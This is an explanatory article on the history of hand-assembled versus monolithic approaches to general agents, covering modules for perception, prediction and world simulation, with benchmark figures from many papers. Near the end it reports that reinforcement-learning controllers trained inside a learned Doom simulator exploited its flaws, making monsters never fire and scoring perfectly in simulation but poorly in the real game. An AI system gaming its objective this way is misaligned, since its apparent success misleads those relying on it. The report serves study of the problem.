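# Why hand-assembled cognitive architectures lost to scaled monolithic models

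## The plan to build a general agent from parts

A general agent is an AI system that can perceive, reason and act across many kinds of task, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one. In the 2010s, many researchers expected to build such an agent from separate parts for recognising objects, predicting what comes next, simulating the results of actions, and reasoning about how things relate. From about 2020, single large networks took over most of these tasks. Engineers train each network as a whole on very broad data, without specifying in advance which parts of it will do what.

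Agents assembled from parts belong to the older tradition of cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design that specifies which parts a mind or agent has and how they work together. Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples. A module is a part that the designers give one job, such as recognising objects. An interface is the form in which one module passes information to another. It may be a list of objects and their positions, which a person can read, or a vector, which is a row of numbers that a person usually can't interpret at first sight.

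Most modules of the 2010s were neural networks, and so are the monolithic models that replaced them. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The weights are the network's parameters. Training repeatedly uses backpropagation to work out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the output's error, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

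End-to-end training applies this to all the parts of a system together, using only the error of the final output. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tried it in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* on robots doing jobs such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. Such robots often relied on hand-engineered components for perception, for estimating the state of the scene and for low-level control. Levine and colleagues instead trained one network of 92,000 parameters to turn raw camera images into motor torques.

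Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some preference among them. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a design that favours some solutions before the learner has seen any data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a toy example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess which other strings are. A learner biased towards counting guesses "3,4 -> 5", while one biased towards strings that share characters with the example guesses "3,4 -> 3". The standard example in engineering is the convolutional network, which runs the same small filter over every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) also treats the choice of which representations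 in a network may interact as an inductive bias.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and in each layer the representation of one token can draw on those of other tokens, however distant. A large language model is typically a transformer trained on trillions of tokens to predict the next one. Its layers have nearly the same design, and engineers don't assign one to grammar and another to arithmetic. Such a network is a monolithic model because training determines which parts do what. A system is hand-assembled if people chose its parts, even if each part then learns its own job.

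### The case for parts

In 2015 DeepMind, the London laboratory, published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. It matched or beat human-level play on 29 of 49 games, but did very badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) centred the best-known argument for richer designs on this failure. After 924 hours of play, the DQN scored less than a tenth of what a professional games tester managed with about two hours of practice. Improved versions later reached 96% of the professional's score, but still needed hundreds of hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

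Speed was only half of the complaint. A person who has learned Frostbite can at once play for the lowest possible score, or try to touch every floe exactly once, and the DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal. Lake and colleagues took this as a sign that people build a model of the game and then plan with it, whereas the network had learned a mapping from screens to joystick moves. They listed the ingredients that they thought such model-building required:

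- intuitive physics, the infant's expectation that objects persist, hold together and do not pass through each other;
- intuitive psychology, the expectation that other agents have goals and beliefs and act efficiently on them;
- compositionality, the building of new ideas by recombining old ones;
- causality, the modelling of how the observed data came about;
- learning-to-learn, the use of earlier tasks to speed up later ones;
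- fast inference, in which quick pattern recognition stands in for slow reasoning over rich models.

Their main example was Bayesian Program Learning, a program that represents a handwritten character as a small procedure for drawing it, with strokes made of sub-strokes and joined by relations. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from one example as well as people do. People were wrong 4% of the time on this test, compared with 23% for the best convolutional networks trained on the same characters.

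This is only partly a plan for modules. Lake and colleagues said that an ingredient might be innate, built in or learned, and they took no side. But the implementations they found most promising look very much like modules. They describe an intuitive physics engine that takes in a scene from perception, simulates what happens next and passes the result to other reasoning systems. They also expected flexible planning to need a model of the environment that an agent could combine "modularly" with any new goal. Some researchers hoped that enough data, varied tasks and computing power would produce the same abilities in an ordinary network, but Lake and colleagues were "not sure it is a realistic" hope. They argued that evolution had searched over brain structures, while gradient-based learning only adjusts weights inside a structure that somebody has already fixed.

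The other argument for building from parts drew on the brain. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) wrote that the human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and that brains have distinct, interacting subsystems for memory, language and cognitive control rather than learning by optimising one uniform network. They interpreted several successes of the time in these terms. The DQN stored past experiences and replayed them during training, which they compared to a very primitive hippocampus, the brain structure that records single episodes. The differentiable neural computer, a 2016 DeepMind system, had separate modules for control and storage, as psychologists' models of working memory do, and learned to find the shortest route through a graph resembling an underground map. For planning, they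 pointed to agents with a controller and a separate model of the environment.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A working brain proves that a modular architecture can be enough for general intelligence, but it doesn't prove that engineers have to design the modules, since nobody designed the brain's. Hassabis and colleagues partly concede this. They call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and they wanted agents to learn their internal models from experience, without strong assumptions handcrafted by the experimenter.

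In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, DeepMind's reply to Lake, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), again including Hassabis, accepted the list of ingredients but objected to building them in by hand. They argued that physics and the psychology of other minds suit hand design because mature sciences of both exist, but that comparable models of Japanese cuisine or ice skating would be hard to write down. They also answered the standard complaint that networks need a great deal of training before they can learn quickly. Whoever programs pen strokes into a character model draws on a lifetime of seeing and writing characters, so the designer's experience serves as the hand-built model's "pretraining". Botvinick and colleagues were willing to build in generic assumptions, such as the convolutional network's insensitivity to position, or the assumption that scenes contain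 objects that interact.

### Finding the pieces and putting them together

Clune (2019), a critic of the plan, named it the "manual AI approach" in *AI-GAs* and split it into two phases. Phase One is to discover each piece that intelligence might require, and Phase Two is to combine the pieces into one very complex machine. Clune thought most of the field was implicitly following this plan, because a typical paper introduced or refined one building block. *AI-GAs* lists more than fifty such blocks, such as convolution, writeable memory, planning algorithms and theory of mind, and calls the list "very partial".

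Nearly all the work was going into Phase One, and Clune gave reasons to expect trouble in Phase Two. The pieces can fit together in a great many ways, and a version of a module that works well with some parts may fail with others. When a machine of a hundred learned parts misbehaves, an engineer can hardly tell which part to adjust. The most ambitious combinations Clune could cite had joined between six and thirteen pieces, and even then researchers could not measure what every piece contributed, let alone every combination. Small academic teams that publish several papers a year are also badly suited to a job that might resemble the Apollo programme.

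Clune preferred that as much of the system as possible be learned, citing computer vision. Researchers first programmed vision systems by hand, then designed the visual features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 trained the entire system. Clune expected network design to follow the same course, with an outer algorithm searching for architectures, learning rules and training environments. The forecast was right that more would be learned, but so far it has been wrong about how. Clune thought the search would produce many different modules wired together, as in animal brains, but the systems that took over have a very repetitive architecture designed by people.

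### Who divides the system, and how it learns

People in this debate often conflate two questions. The first is whether the designers or the training process divides the system into parts. The second is whether the parts learn jointly, from the error of the whole system, or separately. The parts of a hand-assembled system can learn either way.

| System | Who decides the parts | How the parts learn | What passes between them |
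|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based architecture, such as Soar | Designers | No end-to-end training; people write much of the knowledge as rules | Symbols |
| Pipeline of a vision network and a control network | Designers | Separately, each on its own task | For example, a list of objects and positions |
| Differentiable neural computer | Designers | Jointly, end to end | Vectors that a controller writes to and reads from memory |
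| Large language model | Training, inside a uniform design | Jointly, end to end | Vectors, from layer to layer |

The third row matters most for the history. Many of the decade's designed modules could be trained end to end, alone or as parts of larger networks, and Lake and colleagues described the systems they wanted to go beyond as deep networks "trained end-to-end". Both sides already accepted joint training, but they still disagreed about how much structure people should design before training began.

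Joint training can also cause problems once designers have divided a network into modules. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) built test problems out of several non-trivial modules and found that training them together could be very inefficient. In the worst case, no module learned anything, although each could learn if the others were already trained and held fixed. The paper describes its problems as "somewhat contrived", so it is not evidence that practical systems were failing for this reason, but it does show that training hand-designed modules jointly does not guarantee a working system.

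The first question also has intermediate answers. A transformer contains many human design decisions, and attention, the mechanism that lets tokens use information from one another, was on Clune's list of building blocks. The designers decided how information could move through the model, but not which part should handle objects, grammar, or other people's intentions.

### What "lost" means

Large monolithic models displaced hand-assembled architectures as the main route to general agents. But nobody proved that the hand-assembled approach could not work, and designed modules remain in use.

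The abilities that Lake and colleagues asked for in 2016 did turn out to matter, but networks acquired a good part of them through training instead of having them built in. Lake co-wrote the 2025 paper on symbols, which holds that modern networks show compositionality, productivity (the ability to produce and handle new structures) and, after suitable training, fast learning from few examples. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated had a syntactic structure absent from its training data. Griffiths and colleagues add that these networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems such as language and program code, so symbols still describe the problem even if nobody builds them into the network. A year later, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reported approximate symbolic structure inside a wide range of models.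 Lake and colleagues' complaint about data has held up much better than the plan to build these abilities in, since a language model learns from trillions of words and a person from perhaps 10 to 100 million.

Some well-funded researchers still expect the main approach to change. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, describes two start-ups that had each raised more than $1 billion for other approaches. AMI Labs builds models of how actions change the world, and Ineffable Intelligence wants agents to learn from their own experience without human data. Both still rely on learning. The companies in the article that come closest to the old plan of assembling an agent from parts combine language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. One of them, Unreasonable Labs, had raised $13.5 million.

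### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

- 2014: DeepMind researchers publish the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory that it learns to read and write.
- 2015: The DQN learns Atari games from pixels. Levine and colleagues train robot vision and control as one network.
- 2016: AlphaGo, which joins convolutional networks to a search over future moves, defeats the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lake and colleagues publish their list of ingredients.
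- 2017: Hassabis and colleagues make the case from neuroscience, and Botvinick and colleagues argue for agents that learn their own models. Google researchers introduce the transformer.
- 2018: *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* sets out how network building blocks carry assumptions about entities and relations.
- 2019: Clune names the manual approach. OpenAI releases GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
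- 2020: OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, picks up new tasks from a few examples in its input.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach the general public.
- 2025: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, declares the age of scaling over and the field "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of relying on language models, leaves Meta.
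- 2026: Scaled transformers still lead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, puts the chance that general intelligence needs one or two more big ideas at roughly 50%, as Transformer reports.

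## Modules for perception and prediction

An image reaches a computer as a grid of colour values. A perception module had to turn that grid into a description that other modules could use, ideally a list of objects and their properties. CLEVR, a set of computer-generated test scenes, has labels in this form. Each image shows three to ten simple solids, and the labels give every solid's position, shape, material, colour and size. With such a list, a reasoning module can work out whether the red cube is left of the metal sphere without processing any pixels.

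Producing the list of objects was so hard that researchers often skipped this step. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) noted in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* that models meant to reason about objects typically got them from a simulator or a game engine. Their examples include OpenAI's Dota 2 player and DeepMind's StarCraft II player. An agent in the real world has no game engine, so building such an agent from parts required a module that could find objects by itself.

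### Capsule networks

In a convolutional network, each unit outputs a single number that indicates how strongly some feature is present. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) argued in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* that convolution lets this design handle changes of position, but not rotation, stretching or other changes of viewpoint. To cover those, engineers must add either more detectors or more labelled examples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can change.

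A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's direction encodes the properties of a part or object, such as its size, slant and thickness, and its length encodes the probability that the part or object is present. To keep the length below 1, the network rescales a capsule's total input s to an output v of length |v| = |s|² / (1 + |s|²). An input of length 3 gives an output of length 0.9, and an input of length 0.1 gives an output of length about 0.01.

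Capsules in one layer stand for parts and capsules in the next layer for wholes, so the network has to decide which part belongs to which whole. Sabour and colleagues called their method routing by agreement:

1. Each part capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each possible whole.
2. The part capsule divides its output among the wholes in shares that add up to 1. At first the shares are equal.
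3. Each whole capsule adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by the shares, and rescales the sum.
4. The network compares each prediction with that result, using the scalar product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. Where they agree, the share grows.
5. The network repeats steps 2 to 4, usually for three rounds in all.

Suppose an image contains a loop above a stroke. If the loop and the stroke both predict a 9 of the same size and slant, their predictions add up to a long vector, and both send more of their output to the capsule for 9. Their predictions for an 8 point in different directions and partly cancel, so they send less and less to the capsule for 8. Backpropagation trains the matrices, but the network recalculates how much each part sends to each capsule for every image.

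This worked very well on small images of handwritten digits. The capsule network misread 0.25% of the standard MNIST test set, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. When Sabour and colleagues laid one digit over another, so that the boxes around them overlapped by 80% on average, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. They also tested two networks on digits with small distortions that neither had seen in training. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although both scored about 99.2% on undistorted digits. The vectors were also partly readable. One of the 16 numbers in a digit's vector almost always encoded the digit's width.

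Capsule networks did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Seven of them combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about what convolutional networks had achieved when first tried on the same photographs. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds. A capsule network does best when it can account for everything in the image, which is easy with a black background and very hard with a street or a forest. They expected capsules to need "a lot more small insights" to beat convolutional networks, which were already highly developed. Capsules also ran badly on the accelerator chips the rest of the field used.

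### The recursive cortical network

Vicarious, a start-up co-founded by Dileep George, built in much more knowledge about images. Its recursive cortical network is a generative model, meaning that it describes how objects give rise to images. It recognises an object by finding the description that best explains the image. The company's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) lists the assumptions behind the design, most of them taken from studies of the visual cortex. The network assumes that objects are separate from backgrounds, that an object's contour is separate from its surface, and that large shapes consist of smaller ones.

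*Projection* (2021) explains that recognition runs in two directions. A pass up the hierarchy suggests which letters might be present, and a pass back down then checks whether the contours each letter implies are in the image. Sideways connections between neighbouring features keep the contours smooth, so the network can bend a letter a long way without breaking it into unrelated strokes.

Vicarious tried the network on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs. One model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A CAPTCHA counts as broken once a program solves 1%. A model tuned to a single style solved up to 90%. According to the review *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), the network learned from clean letters in representative fonts, whereas convolutional CAPTCHA breakers needed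 large sets of distorted examples. One deep-learning system needed millions of labelled examples for a single style, according to a passage from the original *Science* paper quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2017).

The network's most quoted number, the 300-fold saving in training data that George reports in *A generative model for vision*, comes from a different test, a benchmark of text in natural scenes. The network also beat the deep networks it was compared with on that benchmark.

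The recursive cortical network led in accuracy on CAPTCHAs for about a year. Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network end to end and reached human-level performance on Vicarious's own reCAPTCHA set, more than 20 percentage points above the recursive cortical network. The same design also set records on handwriting, licence plates and house numbers. It learned from images labelled with their full text, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network could have learned the task from clean letters alone. The hand-built assumptions did reduce the data needed, but labelled text images were not scarce enough for this to be a lasting advantage, and the assumptions about contours and surfaces had no obvious use outside vision. Alphabet acquired Vicarious in 2022 and folded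 it into Intrinsic, its robotics software company.

### Slot Attention

Locatello and colleagues at Google developed Slot Attention, which represents objects with interchangeable vectors called slots. Any slot can hold any object, whereas a capsule for the digit 4 can represent only a 4. Slot Attention also finds all the objects at once. Earlier systems such as Attend-Infer-Repeat found them one at a time, and *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) identifies this bottleneck as the main motive for the new design.

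An ordinary convolutional network first turns the image into a set of feature vectors, each describing one region. The module then fills a fixed number of slots with random values and refines them over three rounds. In each round, it scores how well every feature matches every slot and converts the scores into shares. Each feature's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. If a patch of red has a score of 2 with the first slot and 0 with each of the other two, the first slot gets e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79% of the patch, and the others get about 11% each. The module then averages the features for each slot, weighted by that slot's shares, and a small network, the same one for every slot, uses the average to update the slot. In the next round, a slot that already holds most of a red cube matches the rest of the cube better.

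The module learns to separate objects without object labels. During training, a decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask that marks where the part belongs, then combines the parts. The only error signal is the difference between the combined image and the original. Dividing the scene by object turns out to be an efficient way to encode it in a few slots.

Locatello and colleagues scored the resulting masks by how closely they matched the true objects, where 100% is a perfect grouping and about 0% is a random one. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects and 91.3% on a set of overlapping flat shapes. MONet, an earlier object-finding network, scored 96.2% and 90.4%. When they replaced the competition with a plain network that wrote directly into the slots, the scores dropped to about 60%. The trained module also worked on scenes of up to ten objects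 when given more slots.

These scenes were all synthetic, with simple backgrounds. Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with more complicated backgrounds and textures, because the error signal measures how accurately the model reproduces pixels. Grass fills many more pixels than the ball lying on it. Capsules had similar difficulty on CIFAR-10.

### The Vision Transformer

Four months after Slot Attention, a Google team that included five people who had worked on it published a network with almost no built-in knowledge of images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer as if they were words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network converts each patch into a vector, adds a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence, and passes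 everything through the transformer's layers. An extra token gathers information from the patches, and a classifier uses it to predict the image's class. At the start of training, the position vectors don't indicate which patches are neighbours.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained this Vision Transformer on three labelled image collections of different sizes, then adapted it to ImageNet, the standard test, which involves sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly.

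| Images in first training stage | Base model (86 million parameters) | Large model (307 million) | Huge model (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not reported |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers trailed convolutional networks of similar size by a few percentage points, and the large transformer did worse than the base one. When trained on the larger collections, the transformers overtook the convolutional networks. At higher image resolution and with some further refinements, the huge model reached 88.55% accuracy, compared with 87.54% for the best convolutional network trained on the same 303 million images, and took about a quarter of the computing time to train. A second experiment varied only the amount of data. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional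 network of about the same speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

The transformer had learned some of what a convolutional network has built in. The position vectors of nearby patches became similar, as did those of patches in the same row or column. In the lower layers, some of the attention mechanisms used only nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does, while others used most of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

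Later comparisons weaken the case against convolution. The convolutional rivals of 2020 were mostly ResNets, a design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the ResNet step by step with design choices from transformers, while keeping it purely convolutional, and the result competed well with transformers on accuracy and scalability. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their largest network scored 90.3% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, and 90.4% with an extra training technique. A comparable transformer had scored 90.2%, and they estimated that it would have needed about 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. The convolutional networks' error also fell in a regular way as computation grew, as it does in language models.

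With enough data and computation, it makes little difference whether engineers build in convolution's assumption that nearby pixels belong together or let the network learn it. Harm from that assumption therefore does not explain why the Vision Transformer won. Smith and colleagues do acknowledge that transformers have one practical advantage, since similar components can handle several kinds of input. This matters a great deal for a general agent because one network can then take in text and images together, without a hand-designed list of objects in between.

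However, an ImageNet score doesn't show whether such networks can replace an object-finding module. The test requires one label per photograph, and a network can often produce the label "cow" based on the meadow, without separating the cow from the grass.

### Finding objects in 2025

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models separate objects. They compared the best slot-based systems with two segmentation models, which outline every object in an image without naming it. The two were Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta trained on 11 million images, and HQES, trained on only 151,000. The test scenes contained up to 23 realistic scanned objects in front of detailed backgrounds.

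On the more crowded of two test sets, the best slot-based score for grouping pixels by object was 71.1%, while HQES scored 87.2% and SAM 84.7%. The gap was wider on a stricter measure of how well the outlines fit, where the best slot system scored 29.9%, HQES 63.8% and SAM 69.7%. The best slot system had trained on scenes of this kind, but neither segmentation model had. The comparison is not quite even, because segmentation models learn from images with the outlines marked and slot systems have to discover objects without that help, though this hardly matters to somebody who just needs a working perception module.

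Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the field has largely achieved its goal of separating objects, by means other than slots. Researchers had long said that object-based representations would let systems learn from fewer examples and identify causes, but Rubinstein and colleagues found a consistent lack of evidence for either claim. Their own experiments support a narrower benefit, in classifying images with misleading backgrounds. They cut each object out of its background and gave the pieces to an image classifier. On synthetic images of this kind, the classifier got 78.5% right with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from a slot system. LLaVA 1.5, a general vision-language model, got 73.3%. The method depends on choosing the piece that matters, which remains an open problem. One of their two ways of choosing a piece uses the correct answer, which a working system wouldn't have.

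Work on slots continues, but it now relies on general-purpose networks. DINOSAUR, one of the systems in the comparison, trains its slots to reconstruct features rather than raw pixels. The features come from DINO, a large network trained on unlabelled images. SlotDiffusion uses features from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and SAM contains a Vision Transformer. Perception modules with readable output therefore exist and are much better than those of 2017. Their designers still choose the task, outlining objects, but the modules learn what objects look like from large collections of images.

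### Predictive coding and PredNet

Many plans for a modular agent also included a part that predicted the next sensory input. The idea has a long history in neuroscience, where it is called predictive coding. In this theory, higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the difference between the predicted and actual activity, so they send hardly anything when a scene unfolds as expected.

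Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, turned the theory into a network for video, which they called PredNet. Each layer has four parts: an input, a memory, a prediction and an error. For every new frame, the network works through them in a fixed order:

1. Starting from the top, each layer updates its memory from its previous state, its own last error and the memory of the layer above.
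2. From its memory, each layer predicts its next input. The lowest layer predicts the pixels of the frame.
3. Each layer subtracts the prediction from the input that actually arrives. It keeps two sets of errors, one for places where the input was higher than predicted and one for places where it was lower.
4. The errors, after a convolution, become the input of the next layer up.

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on about 41,000 frames from a camera on a car in Germany and tested it on video from Los Angeles. Its average squared error per pixel was 0.00313, compared with 0.00795 for repeating the last frame. A control network of the same general design, which passed ordinary features upwards instead of prediction errors, had an error of 0.00367. Passing only prediction errors upwards therefore helped, but the control network achieved most of PredNet's improvement over repeating the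 last frame.

PredNet predicted best when training counted only the error in the pixels, and weighting every layer's error equally made the predictions considerably worse. This fitted the theory badly, because if every layer is a predictor in its own right, training should reduce the errors in all of them. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, found the same pattern on another set of videos. They also found that the average error grew towards the top of the network, whereas under the theory it should shrink as each layer explains away part of the signal. In practice, the upper layers worked together as one deep network that helped the lowest layer predict the pixels.

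Rane and colleagues tested PredNet on 220,000 short clips of people handling objects, with labels as fine as "pretending to put something on a table". When they fed its predictions back in to look further ahead, it went back to copying the last frame after two steps. They also added a classifier to the network and trained it to name the action, which it did correctly 28.2% of the time, compared with 51.38% for the best system at the time. Where several futures were possible, the predictions became blurred. A thumb in one clip could move up, move down or stay still, and a network that must output a single image minimizes its average error by blending all three.

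Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins founded in 2005 with Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky, stayed closer to the biology. Its hierarchical temporal memory consists of columns of cells, and each column responds to some feature of the input. A cell that recognises the current context prepares to fire before its feature arrives. If the feature then appears, only the prepared cells fire, so the same note activates different cells in different melodies. If no cell was prepared, every cell in the column fires, which marks the feature as unexpected. Cells learn without backpropagation, by strengthening the connections that led to correct predictions and weakening the others. The network can therefore keep learning from a live data stream, and Numenta used it mainly to detect anomalies in such streams. But a purely local learning rule cannot carry the error in a final answer back to the early stages that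 contributed to it, as end-to-end training does. Hierarchical temporal memory never became a standard part of larger systems.

### Prediction as the objective of the whole model

In a result that anticipated later work, PredNet learned features from video prediction that were useful for another task. Lotter and colleagues trained it to predict driving videos, then fitted a linear layer to read the car's steering angle from its internal state. With 25,000 labelled examples, the mean squared error was 2.14. A convolutional network that other researchers had trained directly on 396,000 labelled examples had an error of about 4, although it saw only one frame at a time. Lotter and colleagues argued that accurate prediction requires at least an implicit model of objects and how they move.

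If that is right, prediction doesn't need a module of its own. It can be the task on which engineers train the entire network, and whatever the network needs for predicting well will form inside it. Language models are built on this idea. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training reduces the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

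L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose that a text begins "The ball rolled off the table and" and continues "fell to the floor". A partly trained model might give these invented probabilities:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| fell | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| to | 0.40 | 0.92 |
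| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| floor | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses add up to 3.22, an average of 0.80 per token. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to each correct token would have a loss of zero.

The largest share of the loss here comes from "floor". Suppose the model had given "ground" a probability of 0.45 at that point. The model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's predicted probability minus 1 if the token occurred, or minus 0 if it didn't. For "floor" that is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and for "ground" it is 0.45 − 0 = 0.45, so training raises the score of "floor" and lowers that of "ground". These slopes are prediction errors, as in predictive coding. But while PredNet passes errors from layer to layer whenever it runs, a language model computes them only in training, when backpropagation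 uses them to adjust the weights of every layer at once.

"Ground" was a reasonable guess, and the loss allows for this. If texts like this one continue with "ground" 60% of the time and "floor" 40%, the model minimizes its average loss by predicting those probabilities. It can give each word its own probability, whereas PredNet had to blend the possible next frames into one picture. This is easy with text because the vocabulary is finite, but the number of possible next frames in a video is astronomically large.

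To better predict "floor" in a passage about a ball falling from a table, a model has to use grammar, the earlier mention of the table, and something about what unsupported balls do, or at least about what people write about them. The training objective leaves open whether the model represents the ball as an object. The designers of a modular agent would have decided that in advance and passed the forecasts to a separate planner. With a language model, engineers generate text with the same network by choosing a token from its predictions, adding it to the input and running the model again. Later training usually adds other objectives, such as human approval or correct answers, but it adjusts the network already trained on prediction.

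Vision models moved away from labelled data later than language models did. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried training a Vision Transformer without labels, by hiding half of each image's patches and having it predict their average colours. It then reached 79.9% on ImageNet, 2 percentage points better than a network trained from scratch but still 4 points behind one that had first learned from labelled images. In 2020, a general-purpose network could already do without a hand-designed perception module. But the best image classifiers still depended on labels, while language models were learning mostly from raw text.

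## Modules for simulating the world

PredNet and language models learn to predict what comes next in a recording. An agent choosing an action needs predictions that depend on its choice, such as what happens if it brakes or turns left. Researchers call a learned model that makes such predictions a world model. The term has since spread to many kinds of video generator. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". The same article gives Yann LeCun's narrower definition, something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

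With an accurate world model, an agent can try out actions in simulation before taking them. A robot can drop a simulated cup repeatedly without breaking anything, and a game player can use one model for many goals. The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. If each simulated step had a 95% chance of being right, only about 60% of ten-step simulations would be right throughout, and only about 8% of fifty-step ones. Searching for the plan with the best simulated outcome makes this worse, since some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them.

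### A compressor, a predictor and a controller

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent from three parts and trained each one separately. For a car-racing video game, they worked in four steps:

1. They recorded 10,000 runs in which the car took random actions.
2. They trained an image compressor with 4.3 million parameters to turn each frame into 32 numbers, from which a decoder could roughly rebuild the frame.
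3. They trained a predictor, a network with 422,000 parameters that carries a memory from one step to the next. From the current 32 numbers, the action and its memory, it predicted the next 32 numbers.
4. They trained a controller with only 867 parameters to turn the 32 numbers and the predictor's memory into steering, acceleration and braking. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many versions of the controller in the game and concentrated its search around those that scored best.

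The predictor output a probability distribution with several peaks, so it could represent "the monster fires" and "the monster doesn't fire" as separate possibilities, which PredNet couldn't do. Ha and Schmidhuber could have trained the compressor and the predictor together, but they found it more practical to train them separately. Each took under an hour to train on one graphics chip.

The racing game counts as solved at an average of 900 points over 100 tracks. The agent scored 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. When the controller received only the compressed image, without the predictor's memory, the car wobbled and scored 632. The memory held information about what was likely to happen next, and the controller used it as an extra input without simulating anything while driving.

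The second experiment did use the model as a simulator. In a scene from the shooting game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the predictor to forecast the player's death as well as the next frame, then trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation. In the real game, the best controller survived for 1,092 steps on average, compared with 820 for the best entry on the leaderboard.

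Some earlier controllers had exploited flaws in the simulation. They moved so that the simulated monsters never fired, or made fireballs vanish as they formed, and neither trick works in the real game. The controller could find such tricks efficiently because it received the predictor's memory as an input, as if a player could read the game engine's internal variables. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulation more random, using a setting called temperature.

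| Temperature | Average survival in the simulation | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperature settings, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survives for 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired at all. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the simulation too hard to learn from. The added randomness did not correct the errors, and finding the right setting required testing controllers in the real game.

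### Learning when to ignore the simulator

In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) tried another remedy. They let a network learn how much to rely on a simulator. For each possible action, their agent simulated the five steps that would follow. An encoder network summarised each simulated sequence. A final network then chose an action using these summaries and the output of a second path that used only the real screen.

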